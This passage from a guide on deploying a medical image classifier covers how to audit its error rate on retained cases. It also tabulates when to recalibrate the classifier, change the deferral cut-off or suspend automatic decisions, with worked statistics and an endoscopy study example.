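The bound holds only if the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, finding none in 300 cases gives a bound of about 1.2%. A bound of 1% may also be too weak for a dangerous class, since it allows up to 100 missed melanomas in 10,000 retained cases. A clinic can audit "common mole" answers more heavily than "melanoma" answers, but must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Showing that the error rate is below 1% for each of five predicted classes takes about 1,500 cases, even if the audit finds no errors.

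### When to recalibrate, change the cut-off or suspend

The organisation should decide in advance which readings will lead to action. This table assumes a limit of 1% on errors among retained cases.

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities no longer match accuracy, but confident answers are still right more often than doubtful ones | Recalibrate on recent labelled cases, then set a new cut-off |
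| The experts' lead over the model on deferred cases has grown or shrunk, or the costs have changed | Set a new cut-off |
| The deferral rate or score distribution has shifted | Audit extra cases from the affected source before changing anything |
| The audit finds 1 to 6 errors in 300 | Audit more cases, because the result is inconclusive |
| The audit finds 7 or more errors in 300 | Suspend automatic decisions |
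| Errors cluster in one class, group or site, or the true class is missing from the list | Suspend automatic decisions for the cases affected, and retrain |

The limit of seven errors allows for chance. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, an audit would find seven or more errors only about 3% of the time. Inconclusive results will be common even for a good system, because with a true error rate of 0.5%, only 22% of audits would find no errors. An organisation that needs to prove its error rate is below 1% should therefore plan to audit more than 300 cases.

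Recalibration can make a classifier look reliable when it still separates the classes poorly. In the endoscopy study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, the AUROC for telling diseased from normal images fell from 0.99 to 0.72 on unfamiliar resolutions, and stayed there after temperature scaling had corrected the probabilities. They recommend choosing the coverage that meets a minimum sensitivity on labelled images from the new setting. If no useful coverage meets that minimum, the classifier shouldn't decide any of those cases alone.
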